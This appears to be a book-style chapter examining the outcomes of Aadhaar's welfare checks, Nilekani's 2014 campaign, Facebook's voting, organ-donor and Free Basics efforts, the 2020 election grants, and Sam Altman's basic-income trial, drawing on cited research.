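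The Aadhaar check alone did not reduce leakage. It raised the cost of collecting a ration by about 17%, partly because people made wasted trips to the shop. About 23% of households had no Aadhaar number linked to their ration card when the experiment began, and they lost 10% of their benefits on average.

In July 2017 the state began using the machines' records to decide how much grain to send. If a dealer's machine showed that he should still have stock, officials subtracted it from his next delivery. Many dealers had already sold that grain illegally, and they passed part of the cut on to their customers. In subdistricts that had used the checks from the start, about two-thirds of the reduction came out of leakage and a third out of families' rations. After complaints, the state dropped the policy within months.

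Jharkhand was also cancelling ration cards that it said belonged to "ghosts", or people who did not exist. The economists traced a sample and found that close to 88% of the cancelled cards belonged to genuine households, The Wire reported. This casts doubt on the savings that Indian governments credit to Aadhaar, because their totals often count deleted names as prevented fraud.

*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) reports that corruption did fall in the end, but 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point during the reforms. It attributes most of the harm to how the state managed the change. The economist Jean Drèze and his co-authors had objected that an earlier summary of the findings was too kind to Aadhaar. They argued that the checks caused harm without benefit, and that a few months of reduced deliveries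 did not change that. The disagreement is partly about whether to judge the fingerprint checks alone or together with the use of the data they produced. The experiment supports Drèze on the checks alone, but using the data reduced corruption.

### Why similar technology gave different results

Andhra Pradesh let people who had no card, or whose fingerprint scan failed, collect their money with the old papers. The researchers first regarded this as a loophole, since it also let some nonexistent recipients stay on the rolls, but they came to think it had protected genuine recipients. Jharkhand allowed few exceptions, so a missing Aadhaar link or a failed scan could leave a family without its food rations.

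The two states also had different kinds of theft. A fingerprint proves that a customer came to the shop, which stops a dealer from claiming grain for somebody who doesn't exist, but the dealer can still hand over less than the full 25 kilograms. Much of the theft in Jharkhand happened this way, and families had to rely on the same dealers as before. In Andhra Pradesh, a large part of the theft involved inventing work for people who had done none, which fingerprints made harder.

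The two states also used the money differently. Andhra Pradesh's spending stayed level, so the money officials stopped stealing went to workers. Jharkhand cut its deliveries, and families bore part of the cut. In VoxDev's *Smartcards for smarter payments*, the economists caution that Andhra Pradesh also had a more capable administration than most Indian states and gave the project a lot of senior officials' time. Other governments may find its results hard to repeat. In a later review of both projects, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar put safeguards against exclusion first among five recommendations.

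### Privacy, exclusion and the Supreme Court

The most serious charge against Aadhaar was that it left people hungry. In September 2017 Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl in Jharkhand, died after her family's ration card was cancelled. Her mother said she had starved, but the state government attributed her death to malaria. In 2018 UIDAI told the Supreme Court that authentication for government services succeeded 88% of the time. It argued that people whose scans failed were not thereby refused benefits, because departments had to accept other proof of identity. Practice in Jharkhand could differ greatly from that rule.

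Nilekani pointed to a survey in which 92% of people approved of Aadhaar. A system with that much approval could still seriously harm a minority, and even 1% of India's population is about 14 million people.

Other critics feared surveillance. If banks, phone companies, hospitals and welfare offices all store the same number, someone with access to their databases can combine them into a record of a person's life. Unlike a password, a stolen fingerprint cannot be replaced. In January 2018 a reporter for *The Tribune* paid 500 rupees for a login that displayed the name, address and photograph of anyone whose Aadhaar number she entered. UIDAI replied that no biometric data had leaked and that its computers do not record why someone is authenticating. It also introduced temporary numbers that people can give out instead of their Aadhaar numbers.

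A retired judge, K. S. Puttaswamy, had challenged Aadhaar in the Supreme Court in 2012. The case first produced a unanimous ruling, in August 2017, that Indians have a constitutional right to privacy. In September 2018 five judges decided by four to one that Aadhaar itself was lawful, with limits:

- The government could require it for welfare benefits and income tax.
- It could not require people to link it to bank accounts or mobile phones, and schools could not demand it for admission.
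- Private companies could not insist on it, and UIDAI could keep authentication records for only six months.

The majority accepted that some people would be wrongly excluded but thought the benefits to the poor outweighed this. Justice D. Y. Chandrachud, dissenting, would have struck down the whole Act. He held that the government had misused the money-bill procedure and that people should not have to give up their privacy to get food.

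Parliament loosened the limits in 2019 by letting banks and phone companies accept Aadhaar from customers who offer it voluntarily. Rules issued in January 2025 allow other private businesses to apply to use Aadhaar authentication. Aadhaar now has more than 1.3 billion living holders, who used it to authenticate about 27 billion times in the year to March 2025. UIDAI has since begun checking for duplicates with its own software, which compares faces as well as fingerprints and irises, according to Biometric Update's *UIDAI rolls out home-grown biometric deduplication platform, ID document verification*.

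### Nilekani's defeat in Bangalore South

Nilekani resigned from UIDAI in March 2014 to run for parliament in Bangalore South, in the city where Infosys has its headquarters. He ran for the Congress party, which had appointed him, against the BJP's Ananth Kumar, who had won the seat five times in a row. The seat looked winnable because Kumar's majority had shrunk from 62,271 votes in 2004 to about 37,000 in 2009, and each party held four of the constituency's eight state assembly seats, Firstpost noted before the vote.

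Kumar beat Nilekani by 56.9% to 36.4%, according to Citizen Matters' *Fierce contest between BJP and Congress wiped out AAP, JD(S)*. Nilekani was the richest candidate in the country. Two other well-known newcomers from business also lost: his former Infosys colleague V. Balakrishnan and the banker Meera Sanyal. Business Standard's *Modi wave sweeps technocrats* attributed all three defeats to Modi's popularity.

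The other two Bangalore seats offer a rough test of that explanation, since the Congress candidates there were much less famous:

| Constituency | BJP majority, 2009 | BJP majority, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Bangalore South | 37,000 | 229,000 |
| Bangalore North | 60,000 | 230,000 |
| Bangalore Central | 35,000 | 138,000 |

The BJP gained heavily in all three constituencies, so Modi's popularity probably explains most of Nilekani's defeat. But the party's majority grew most in the seat where Nilekani stood. Differences between the constituencies or Kumar's strength as a candidate could explain that. Still, there is no sign that Nilekani's fame, wealth or record at UIDAI won him many extra votes.

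Nilekani's record may have been hard to campaign on. In early 2014 most Aadhaar holders had little use for their number, because few benefits yet depended on it. Thaksin's voters, by contrast, had used his cheap hospital visits for three years before they re-elected him. Bangalore South was also a fairly prosperous urban seat where many voters already had a passport or a tax card, and the people Nilekani had most wanted to help lived elsewhere.

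domain-b's *Nilekani's unique identity sacrificed at the political altar* (2014) concluded that winning an election and carrying out an IT project require different abilities. Nilekani's career fits that view. Infosys built large computer systems for large organisations, and UIDAI needed much the same thing, along with a chairman who could bargain with ministries. None of this required him to persuade half a million voters to choose him over a familiar local politician.

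Nilekani said on the day of his defeat that he would stay in politics, but he has not stood for election again. He returned to Infosys as chairman in 2017. In July 2026, after protests over leaked exam papers forced out the education minister, Modi put Nilekani in charge of a task force to make national exams secure, according to The Pioneer's *PM Modi announces Nandan Nilekani-led task force on exam reforms* (2026).

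## Facebook's campaigns on voting, organ donation and free internet access

Mark Zuckerberg could reach much of a country by adding a button to Facebook, without the government authority that Nandan Nilekani needed to reach all of India. Facebook used this reach to encourage Americans to vote in 2010 and 2012, sign up organ donors in 2012, and defend a free internet service in India in 2015. In 2020 Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, gave about $350 million of their own money to support American election offices.

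The voting message raised turnout slightly, and the organ-donor feature produced a large but short-lived jump in registrations. In India, Facebook users sent the regulator almost two million messages, most of them supporting the free internet service, but the regulator still banned the kind of pricing the service depended on. The election grants did not noticeably change how many Americans voted or whom they chose, but 29 states have since banned or restricted such gifts.

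### The voting notice of 2010

On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, almost every American adult who opened Facebook saw a notice about voting at the top of the page. It had a link for finding a polling place, a button marked "I Voted" and a count of the users who had clicked it. Most people also saw photographs of up to six friends who had clicked the button.

Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, describe the randomised trial behind the notice, which Facebook ran with researchers at the University of California, San Diego. They divided users by chance into three groups:

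- About 60 million people saw the notice with their friends' faces.
- About 611,000 saw the same notice without the faces.
- About 613,000 saw no notice.

None of these people knew they were in an experiment, as National Geographic's *A 61-million-person experiment on Facebook* pointed out.

People can click "I Voted" without voting, so the researchers matched 6.3 million users to public records of who had voted. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw their friends' faces than among people who saw no notice. The standard error was 0.17 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.06 to 0.72 points.

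The notice without faces had an estimated effect of zero. The estimate is rough (standard error 0.28 points), so a small benefit is possible. But the version with faces beat the one without by 0.39 points, which suggests that seeing friends' faces mattered more than the reminder itself.

Clicks overstated the effect on voting. Of the people who saw faces, 20.0% clicked "I Voted", compared with 18.0% of those who saw the plain notice, a gap about five times as large as the gap in votes. Many of the extra clicks probably came from people who would have voted anyway and wanted their friends to know.

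### How a tiny effect produced hundreds of thousands of votes

An effect of 0.39 percentage points means about four extra voters for every 1,000 people who saw the notice. A trial with 1,000 people in each group would almost certainly have missed it, because chance typically moves the difference between two groups of that size by about two points. Facebook had enough users to detect the effect, and enough for such a small effect to add up to many extra voters.

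The researchers estimated the total cautiously. They had voting records from 13 states with about 40% of the country's registered voters, and about 6.2 million of the users they matched there had seen the faces. Dividing by 0.40 extends the result to the whole country:

0.0039 × 6.2 million ÷ 0.40 ≈ 60,000 extra votes.

This assumes the notice had no effect on users whom the researchers could not match to a voting record. If it had worked equally well on all 60 million people who saw the faces, the total would be about 234,000.

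Most of the votes in the published estimate came from friends of the people who saw the notice. Users were randomly assigned to see it, so Bond and colleagues could test whether people voted more when their friends had seen it. Each close friend who saw it made a person about 0.22 percentage points more likely to vote. They defined close friends as the people a user interacted with most on the site, about 10 of the average user's 149 friends. Other friends had no detectable effect on voting.

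Influence through friends added an estimated 280,000 votes, for a total of 340,000, or 0.14% of the voting-age population. This estimate is less certain than the one for the direct effect. To find out what chance alone would produce, the researchers randomly reshuffled the data on who had seen the notice, and 95% of the results fell between −0.18 and 0.17 points. The actual result, 0.22 points, was just outside that range. The researchers also think some of the influence happened face to face.

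In the 2012 presidential election, Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment with 15 million matched users. A plain comparison gave an effect of 0.17 points, which could have been chance. After allowing for whether each person had voted in 2010, they estimated 0.24 points, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.44. Each close friend who received the notice added 0.10 points, and the average user had about five close friends by the stricter definition used this time. With 14.5 million matched users in the main treatment group, the totals were:

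- direct effect: 0.0024 × 14.5 million ÷ 0.40 ≈ 90,000 votes
- effect through close friends: 0.001 × 5 × 14.5 million ÷ 0.40 ≈ 180,000 votes

The notice apparently had a smaller effect per person than in 2010, but it directly brought out more voters because Facebook had grown. The confidence intervals in both trials came close to zero, so neither trial is conclusive alone, but together they make it likely that the notice raised turnout.

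Facebook's engineering skills suited this task well, because software companies routinely add features, test them on some users and measure the results. Few other organisations could have shown millions of people which of their friends had voted.

That reach is also a reason for concern, because although Facebook showed the notice to almost everyone, a platform could send reminders only to people likely to support one party, and outsiders might not notice. Bond and colleagues point out that 537 votes in Florida decided the 2000 presidential election. *The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)* tested voting reminders in a simulated version of Facebook. Among the 267 people who saw them, the number who had heard of an upcoming special election rose from 55 to 131, while in a control group of the same size it rose from 44 to 50. But the experiment measured awareness and intentions, and Facebook's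 own trials suggest that reminders change actual voting much less.

### The organ-donor feature of 2012

The organ-donor feature came out of conversations between Andrew Cameron, a transplant surgeon at Johns Hopkins University, and Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer. The two Harvard classmates began discussing the shortage of organs at a college reunion in 2011, according to Medical Xpress' *The Facebook effect* (2013). On 1 May 2012 Facebook began letting members add "Organ Donor" to their profiles. When they did, Facebook gave them a link to their state's official register and notified their friends. Kalra (2012) noted in *Facebook and Organ Transplantation* that Zuckerberg signed up first.

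In *Social media and organ donor registration* (2013), Cameron and his colleagues measured the response. On the first day, 13,054 people registered online, 21 times the usual 616. Registrations ranged from about 7 times the normal number in Michigan to 109 times in Georgia.

The surge soon faded. Struck (2013) reported that 39,818 people registered over 13 days, about 33,000 more than the researchers would have expected. A third registered on the first day. The other 12 days averaged about 2,230 registrations each, less than four times the normal number, and by the end the rate had fallen to twice normal. Cameron said the increase continued to shrink over the following weeks.

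The feature almost certainly caused much of the jump, because nothing else is likely to have multiplied registrations by 21 overnight. Registrations at motor vehicle offices did not rise, though the researchers had those figures for only four states and three days. But the study was not a randomised trial, and the researchers could not separate the effect of the feature from that of news coverage about it.

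The campaign has probably saved few lives so far. An estimated 5,000 to 10,000 Americans die each year with usable organs but without having agreed to donate them, according to Medical Xpress. By 2012, about 100 million Americans had registered as donors and roughly 200 million had not. If the 33,000 extra registrants were typical of those 200 million, they would provide only one or two additional donors a year, each of whom could save several people. But most users who displayed their donor status were aged 25 to 35, so few of them will die soon, and researchers may have to wait decades to count the transplants.

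The organ donation feature did not need to change many minds. In a 2005 Gallup poll, 95% of Americans said they supported organ donation, yet only about a third had registered, according to KFF Health News' *Facebook Raises The Status Of Organ Donation, Study Shows*. Facebook showed the registration form to people who already approved and let them tell their friends they had filled it in. The voting notice worked similarly, since few people who see a reminder to vote object to voting.

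A short-lived effect was a bigger problem for organ donation than for voting, because a voting notice has to work for only one day, but a donor register needs new people every year. Cameron said Facebook was considering ways to revive the feature, such as making it more prominent or offering coupons to people who declared themselves donors.

### Free Basics and the objection to it

In India, Zuckerberg asked people to defend one of his company's own products, Free Basics. It let people with a mobile phone use more than 100 websites and apps without paying for data, according to Fortune (2015). These included Facebook and services for health, education and jobs. Facebook decided which services met its technical rules, and its Indian partner, the mobile operator Reliance Communications, carried them for free. Users had to pay for the rest of the internet.

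Critics objected that this violated *net neutrality*, the principle that internet providers should treat all websites and apps equally. If Facebook is free and a rival costs money, poor customers will choose Facebook even if the rival is better. A group of Indian professors sent the telecoms regulator, TRAI (2015), a joint statement calling the proposal misleading and flawed. They objected to letting a private company define what Indian internet users would get.

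Zuckerberg (2015) answered in *Free Basics protects net neutrality*, published in the *Times of India* on 28 December 2015. He asked, "Who could possibly be against this?" and compared the service to a public library, which helps people even though it doesn't have every book. He said that any developer could offer services on it, that any mobile operator could join, and that it had no advertisements. He also said that 15 million people in more than 30 countries had come online through it.

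Zuckerberg's most important claim was that half of the people who first went online through Free Basics paid for full internet access within 30 days. If this was true, the service might have been a route to the whole internet. But he did not say how many of those people would have bought data anyway. Someone about to buy a data plan for a new phone might well try the free service first. Facebook could have tested this by offering Free Basics in randomly chosen districts and comparing data sales there with sales elsewhere.

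Nikhil Pahwa, a journalist who volunteered for the Save the Internet campaign, asked why Facebook had not chosen an approach that respected net neutrality. He pointed out that the Indian operator Aircel had begun offering free, low-speed access to the full internet, according to Global Voices' *Millions of Indians Slam Facebook's Free Basics App* (2015). That option would also have helped people who could not afford data, without giving Facebook an advantage over its competitors.

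### Almost two million messages to the regulator

In December 2015 the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) asked the public whether operators should be allowed to charge different prices for different websites. Reliance suspended Free Basics at TRAI's request while the consultation went on.

Facebook urged its Indian users to send TRAI a message it had written for them. *Indian regulator slams Facebook in row over free Internet* (2016) reported that they could do this with one click, or by dialling a number and hanging up. In its own submission, the company said operators should generally remain free to charge different prices, according to Governance Now's *Facebook goes with telcos to support differential pricing* (2016).

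TRAI received about 2.4 million comments and sorted them by where they came from in TRAI's *Comments received from the stakeholders towards the Consultation Paper* (2016):

| Source | Comments | TRAI's description |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's "support Free Basics" address | More than 1,350,000 | Identical messages with no names or e-mail addresses |
| Facebook's e-mail service | About 544,000 | Mostly support for Free Basics; one answered TRAI's questions |
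| Save the Internet and similar forums | About 484,000 | Nearly identical messages, most of which answered the questions |

Facebook's two channels supplied almost four-fifths of the total. Its opponents also used pre-written messages, but theirs dealt with the pricing rules that TRAI had asked about. TRAI had not mentioned Free Basics in its questions.

On 18 January 2016 a TRAI official wrote to Ankhi Das, Facebook's policy director in India, accusing the company of turning a consultation into a "crudely majoritarian and orchestrated opinion poll". The Hindu reported that TRAI also questioned whether Facebook's users had properly consented to what the company sent on their behalf. Facebook replied that its users' support was "highly relevant" and that it had tried to cooperate.

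On 8 February TRAI banned operators from charging different prices according to content. Its *Prohibition of Discriminatory Tariffs for Data Services Regulations, 2016* (2016) set a fine of 50,000 rupees a day, up to a total of 5 million rupees (about $74,000). Operators could still cut prices for emergency services or give away data that worked on the entire internet.

TRAI gave several reasons. Most Indians were not yet online, so a company that chose their first websites could shape what they knew and believed. Large firms could negotiate free access more easily than new ones. TRAI also doubted that Free Basics would lead people to the full internet, because people who could not afford data before might still be unable to afford it after using a free service. Facebook withdrew Free Basics from India within days.

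A better-run campaign might not have saved the service, since TRAI's objections applied to any scheme that made some websites cheaper than others. But Facebook's campaign was poorly suited to influencing a regulator. Unlike a vote or an organ-donor registration, which counts as soon as somebody makes it, a message to a regulator counts only if officials find it useful. Facebook had sent TRAI more than a million copies of a message that did not address what it had asked.

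Most of the senders were also already on Facebook, so they were not the unconnected people Free Basics was supposed to help, and TRAI could learn little from their clicks about what unconnected people wanted. Clicking also required much less commitment than one might infer from Facebook's total.

The internet companies' 2012 campaign against the Stop Online Piracy Act had gone better than Facebook's campaign in India. Members of Congress have to win elections, so complaints from large numbers of voters worry them more than they worry an appointed regulator. Many other websites and campaigners also opposed that bill, whereas India's best-known internet campaigners opposed Facebook.

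Some organisations later told TRAI that the ban was necessary but left the problem of access unsolved, and TRAI held another consultation on free data. In September 2016 a new operator, Jio, began giving customers months of free access to the full internet, and it later charged very low prices. The ban may have delayed some people's first connection, but hundreds of millions of Indians came online over the next few years without Free Basics.

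### The 2020 grants to election offices

Zuckerberg and Chan's next large effort was outside Facebook. In the autumn of 2020 they gave about $350 million to the Center for Tech and Civic Life (CTCL), a Chicago non-profit, to help local officials run the presidential election during the Covid-19 pandemic. Officials needed masks, temporary staff and equipment to handle a large increase in postal voting. Congress had provided emergency money, but many election experts thought it was too little.

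In *Did private election administration funding advantage Democrats in 2020?*, Lal and Thompson (2024) found that the Center for Tech and Civic Life (CTCL) gave grants to every eligible local government that applied. The typical county with a grant received about 81 cents per adult resident, roughly a tenth of what a local government normally spends on elections. In Wisconsin, where records are unusually detailed, about 40% of the money went to staff and about 40% to equipment such as voting machines and ballot drop boxes.

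Republican critics said the money helped Joe Biden. Scott Walter, president of the conservative Capital Research Center, said CTCL's staff were former Democratic operatives who wanted to help their party, according to Ballotpedia's *Legislation governing private funding for election administration in the United States, 2026* (2026). He asked people to imagine the reaction if the conservative donor Charles Koch's foundation had become involved with election officials.

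The grants went disproportionately to Democratic areas. About 65% of counties where Hillary Clinton had won three-quarters of the two-party vote in 2016 received a grant, compared with about 30% of counties where Donald Trump had done equally well. This was because Democratic counties applied more often. They tended to have larger populations, and some were in states whose officials encouraged applications. Officials in other states threatened to sue counties that applied. Counties with a Democratic election official were also more likely to apply, perhaps because those officials expected higher pandemic costs or were keener on the programme.

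### Whether the grants helped Biden

Lal and Thompson estimated the effect of the grants by comparing 924 counties that received one with 1,670 that did not. A simple difference-in-differences comparison puts the increase in the Democratic vote share at 3.26 points. That is far too high, because Democrats had already been losing ground more slowly for years in the counties that later received grants.

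The researchers therefore gave more weight to counties without grants whose voting had followed a similar path since 1992. They also gave more weight to the past election most like 2020, which was 2016. The estimated effect almost disappeared:

| Method | Democratic vote share | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| Plain difference-in-differences | +3.26 points | +0.24 points |
| Weighted towards similar elections | +0.36 | +0.14 |
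| Weighted towards similar counties | +0.11 | −0.03 |
| Weighted towards both | +0.03 | +0.03 |

The last row is the researchers' preferred estimate. It is precise enough to suggest that the grants are unlikely to have raised the Democratic share by more than about 0.25 points, or turnout by more than about 0.30 points. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the same counties had received the grants in 2016 and found no clear effect then either, as expected. A separate analysis of Wisconsin towns and cities also found no clear benefit to Democrats. Turnout was about 0.7 points lower in places with grants, but the researchers do not regard this as strong evidence that the grants reduced it.

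Although the election was close, only the estimate in the second row of the table is large enough to have changed the result in any state. The researchers consider it the least plausible of their three weighted estimates. An effect of that size could have changed the outcome in Georgia and Arizona but not in Wisconsin or Pennsylvania, so Biden would still have become president.

A rough calculation makes the small effect less surprising. Earlier research suggests that each hour of waiting to vote cuts future turnout by about one percentage point. Suppose a county has two equally busy polling places, one where 75% of people vote Democratic and one where 25% do, and extra staff shorten the wait by 10 minutes at the first only. If shorter waits affect turnout that day as much as they affect future turnout, turnout across the county rises by 0.085 points and the Democratic share by only 0.021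 points. Much of the grant money also went on items such as masks and replacement machines, which should affect turnout even less.

The stated aim of Zuckerberg and Chan's grants was to keep elections running, so these findings do not mean that the money was wasted. Many officials said they would have struggled to report results on time without the grants. One told CTCL that the number of voters would have "crippled" the office if it had relied on local funds. But the recipients had good reason to praise the programme, and nobody has measured how much the grants shortened queues or prevented mistakes.

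### The state bans

The political reaction was much larger than any measured effect on votes. In 2021 and 2022, 24 states banned private money for running elections, according to Ballotpedia's *State of Election Administration Legislation 2023 Year End Report* (2023). A review by Tan, Yoder and colleagues (2025) found that at least 29 states had banned or restricted it by August 2025. The review was for the Center for Election Innovation & Research, which had made similar grants in 2020. Voters in Louisiana and Wisconsin put restrictions into their state constitutions. At least eight states set specific criminal penalties, and in four of them a first offence is a felony. Michigan's voters instead protected local governments' right to accept such money in 2022. The number of states with bans or restrictions was still 29 in July 2026, according to Movement Advancement Project's *Bans on Private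 Funding of Election Offices*.

Many Americans dislike private funding of election offices, whether or not it affects the result. Gaines, Gimpel and Reeves (2026), in *Public Opinion on Private Funding of Public Elections*, surveyed about 3,000 adults in two polls in 2024. Support for a ban was about as strong as support for regulation, and very few wanted to allow such funding without rules. Many were undecided, but the main arguments on either side changed few opinions.

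This makes the grants a harder case than the organ-donor button. Election officials chose to apply for the money, much as Facebook users chose to register as donors. But people who vote for the losing side also have a stake in an election, and a billionaire's gift gave some of them a new reason to distrust the result. Evidence that the gift did not change the result may not reassure people who object to its source.

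Tan and colleagues found that only a few of the states that restricted private money for elections appeared to have replaced it with new funds. Pennsylvania did so in the law that introduced its ban. In August 2024 Zuckerberg told the House Judiciary Committee that he would not make a similar gift for that year's election because he wanted to be neutral and to be seen as neutral.

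## Sam Altman's trial of unconditional cash payments

In 2016, Sam Altman proposed a trial of *basic income*, a regular, unconditional payment that is enough to live on. At the time he ran Y Combinator, a firm that invests in young technology companies, and he wanted evidence on cash payments before asking any government to make them. The trial eventually paid 1,000 Americans $1,000 a month for three years. They worked slightly less, spent more and, for about a year, felt less stressed, but their physical health, job quality and politics hardly changed.

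### From a blog post to OpenResearch

In *Basic Income* (2016), Altman predicted that technology would eliminate traditional jobs and create massive new wealth, and that some kind of national basic income would follow. He also thought existing welfare programmes had too much bureaucracy and too many qualifying rules. But he had found little data on how a basic income would work in the United States. He wanted to know whether recipients would "sit around and play video games" or create new things, whether they would be happy, and whether they would produce more economic value than they received.

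Altman was hopeful about the answers. He wrote that in 50 years it would seem ridiculous that society had used the fear of going hungry to motivate people. He admitted, though, that he and his colleagues were "far from experts on this kind of research".

The study began at YC Research, a non-profit lab whose first project had been OpenAI. Altman's *Moving Forward on Basic Income* (2016) said that more than 1,000 people applied to run the study. He chose Elizabeth Rhodes, who had recently finished a doctorate in social work and political science. Business Insider's *One of the biggest VCs in Silicon Valley* reported that a pilot in Oakland, California, gave a handful of people between $1,000 and $2,000. Altman left Y Combinator in 2019, and the lab separated from the firm and became OpenResearch. He remained the study's main funder, according to Mowshowitz's *On the UBI Paper*, though two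 federal science agencies also gave grants.

### How the trial worked

Two charities made the payments, one in ten counties in and around Dallas and the other in nine counties in and around Chicago. They accepted people aged 21 to 40 whose household income in 2019 was at most three times the federal poverty level. The average household had about $29,900 a year, so an extra $12,000 raised its income by about 40%. The charities excluded households that received disability benefits or lived in subsidised housing, because the extra cash might have made them lose that help.

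Most participants had answered a letter offering "$50 or more" a month. The researchers then randomly chose 1,000 of the 3,000 participants to receive $1,000 a month from November 2020 to October 2023. The other 2,000 received $50 a month, which gave them a reason to stay in touch. The payments alone totaled about $39.6 million.

Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, took wage and employment data from employers' reports to state unemployment insurance agencies. Interviewers from the University of Michigan also questioned participants after about 18 and 30 months, reaching 97% and 96% of them. Participants answered monthly online surveys and used a phone app to record how they spent their days. Separate work on health included blood tests.

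The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance, so readers could check whether they had dropped measures that gave disappointing results. They also decided beforehand to give the later years more weight, partly because the first year fell during the Covid-19 pandemic.

### Work and earnings

The table gives the differences between people who received $1,000 a month and people who received $50. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

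| Measure | Difference | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Share employed, from surveys alone | −2.2 points | −4.6 to +0.2 |
| Share employed, from employers' reports alone | −6.6 points | −10.5 to −2.7 |
| Share employed, from both sources | −3.9 points | −7.2 to −0.6 |
| Participant's hours of work per week | −1.4 | −2.6 to −0.2 |
| Participant's and partner's hours per week | −2.4 | −4.0 to −0.8 |
| Participant's yearly wages, from both sources | −$1,600 | −$3,400 to +$200 |
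| Household's yearly income, excluding the payments | −$4,200 | −$6,200 to −$2,200 |

Recipients almost certainly worked less, but it is uncertain how much less. The fall in employment looks three times as large in employers' reports as in the surveys. Informal jobs don't explain the gap, because recipients did not report doing more of them. Vivalt and colleagues suggest that some recipients may not have wanted to tell an interviewer they were out of work, since the payments seem to have made them value work more. The researchers have since revised the combined estimate slightly, to 4.1 points.

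The household figure of $4,200 is probably too high. It comes from asking people for a single total, and for participants' own incomes that kind of question had given a fall of $2,327, when more detailed questions and employers' reports gave $1,803. Reducing the household figure in the same proportion gives

$4,240 × (1,803 ÷ 2,327) ≈ $3,300.

Recipients got $950 a month more than the comparison group, or $11,400 a year. Their household income from other sources fell by about 29 cents for every extra dollar. At that rate, a government would have to pay about $1.41 to raise a household's total income by $1.

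Recipients used most of the time they gained for leisure and did not spend noticeably more time on childcare, exercise or looking for work. They also reported no significant fall in barriers to work such as childcare or transport. Supporters of cash payments often argue that the money helps people keep a job, for example by covering emergency child care, as an interviewee says in Scientific American's *Basic Income Gives Money without Strings. Here’s How People Spend It*.

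The money also did not help recipients hold out for better jobs. Their spells without work lasted 0.8 months longer than the comparison group's average of 7.8 months, but the researchers could rule out a wage increase of more than 60 cents an hour. Recipients were more interested in starting a business, but not clearly more likely to start one. Those in their twenties may have studied more, though that result could be due to chance.

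The drop in work was larger in Texas than in Illinois, and larger among people with no children at home. It grew during the trial, then shrank towards the end, when recipients knew the money was about to stop. After the payments ended, the remaining difference in employers' reports was no longer statistically significant.

### Spending, health and politics

Recipients' households spent at least $300 a month more than the comparison group, mainly on housing, food and cars, according to *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets*. People tend to under-report spending in surveys, so the true increase was probably much larger. Recipients' savings rose a little, but so did their debts, and after three years their net worth was about the same as the comparison group's. By then, 43% of the comparison group had moved to a new home, and the share was 4.1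 percentage points higher among recipients.

*Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found large improvements in stress and in people's ability to afford food during the first year. Both had disappeared by the end of the trial, and the gain in mental health was gone by the second year. Life satisfaction also improved at first and then fell back, so results from a one-year trial would have suggested that cash made people happier and healthier.

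Physical health did not improve, although recipients spent about $20 a month more on medical care and went to hospital and the dentist more often. The researchers could rule out a gain of more than 0.02 standard deviations in overall physical health, which is tiny. Experts they had asked for predictions had expected better results on several measures. The trial was too small to measure the effect on deaths precisely, and its estimate is compatible with a fall of up to 79%. Damage from years of poverty might also take longer than three years to undo.

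The findings on children are mixed. *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* (Krause, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025) reports that recipients spent more on their children and supervised them more closely. They also reported more stress and developmental difficulties in their children, possibly because they were watching more carefully. Most educational outcomes in school records did not change.

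David Broockman, who had surveyed technology founders in 2017, worked with the team on political attitudes. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* found no effect on political participation. Richer Americans vote more and are more conservative on economic questions, but an extra $1,000 a month did not change recipients' voting or economic views by anything close to the usual gap between richer and poorer people. Recipients felt slightly warmer towards their own and other racial groups and towards some politicians. Some also became more inclined to think that people should work to qualify for government help.

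### What the trial says about a basic income

People who think basic income discourages work can point to the 29 cents and to the lack of any offsetting gain in education, businesses or better jobs. Vivalt and colleagues agree that other productive activities did not make up for the drop in work, which they call moderate.

OpenResearch's *Key Findings* gives a milder account. It puts the drop in employment at about 2 points, close to the survey estimate, which it equates to roughly eight fewer days of employment a year. OpenResearch also stresses that recipients had more freedom to make their own decisions. That is a fair defence of the payments if the aim is to make poor people's lives easier, since people who choose to rest value that time. But it doesn't support the stronger claim that people freed from financial worry will "accomplish far more", a possibility Altman raised in 2016.

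Some advocates go further and argue that cash increases work. Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) reviewed more than 40 American pilots and reported that full-time work rose substantially in nearly 60% of them. A rise among recipients is little evidence by itself that the cash caused it. In Altman's trial, employment rose from 58% to 72% among recipients, but it also rose from 59% to 74% in the comparison group. Both groups had joined during the pandemic, when many people were out of work.

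Randomised trials avoid that mistake, and their average result is less discouraging than Altman's. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026), a paper for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, found that employment rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points across the 30 trials with published results on it. But most American pilots have paid less than Altman's or for a shorter time. One in Chelsea, Massachusetts, gave $400 a month for nine months, which gave people little reason to leave a job. Altman's trial is a better guide to the effects of large payments that last for years.

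The trial is a much poorer guide to a permanent national scheme. Recipients knew the money would stop after three years, so most had good reason to keep a job. With a lifelong guarantee they might work less, or they might work more than the trial suggests if some of them were using a temporary windfall to take a break. The trial covered younger adults on low incomes, whereas a basic income would go to everyone. Paying some 260 million American adults $12,000 each would cost about $3.1 trillion a year before any savings on other programmes. Because donors financed the trial, it did not measure how the taxes needed to raise that money would affect work and prices.

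Altman originally wanted the study to help prepare for a time when machines had replaced many workers, but the trial took place while jobs were becoming easier to find. If jobs were scarce, it would matter less that some people stopped looking for work.

### From cash to shares in AI companies

Altman was considering more than cash payments well before the results came out. In a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*, he proposed a tax on large companies, paid in shares, and a tax on land, paid in cash, with the proceeds distributed to every adult citizen. In May 2024, two months before OpenResearch published its first findings, he suggested "universal basic compute", in which everybody would get a portion of the computing power behind a future AI model to use, resell or donate, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*.

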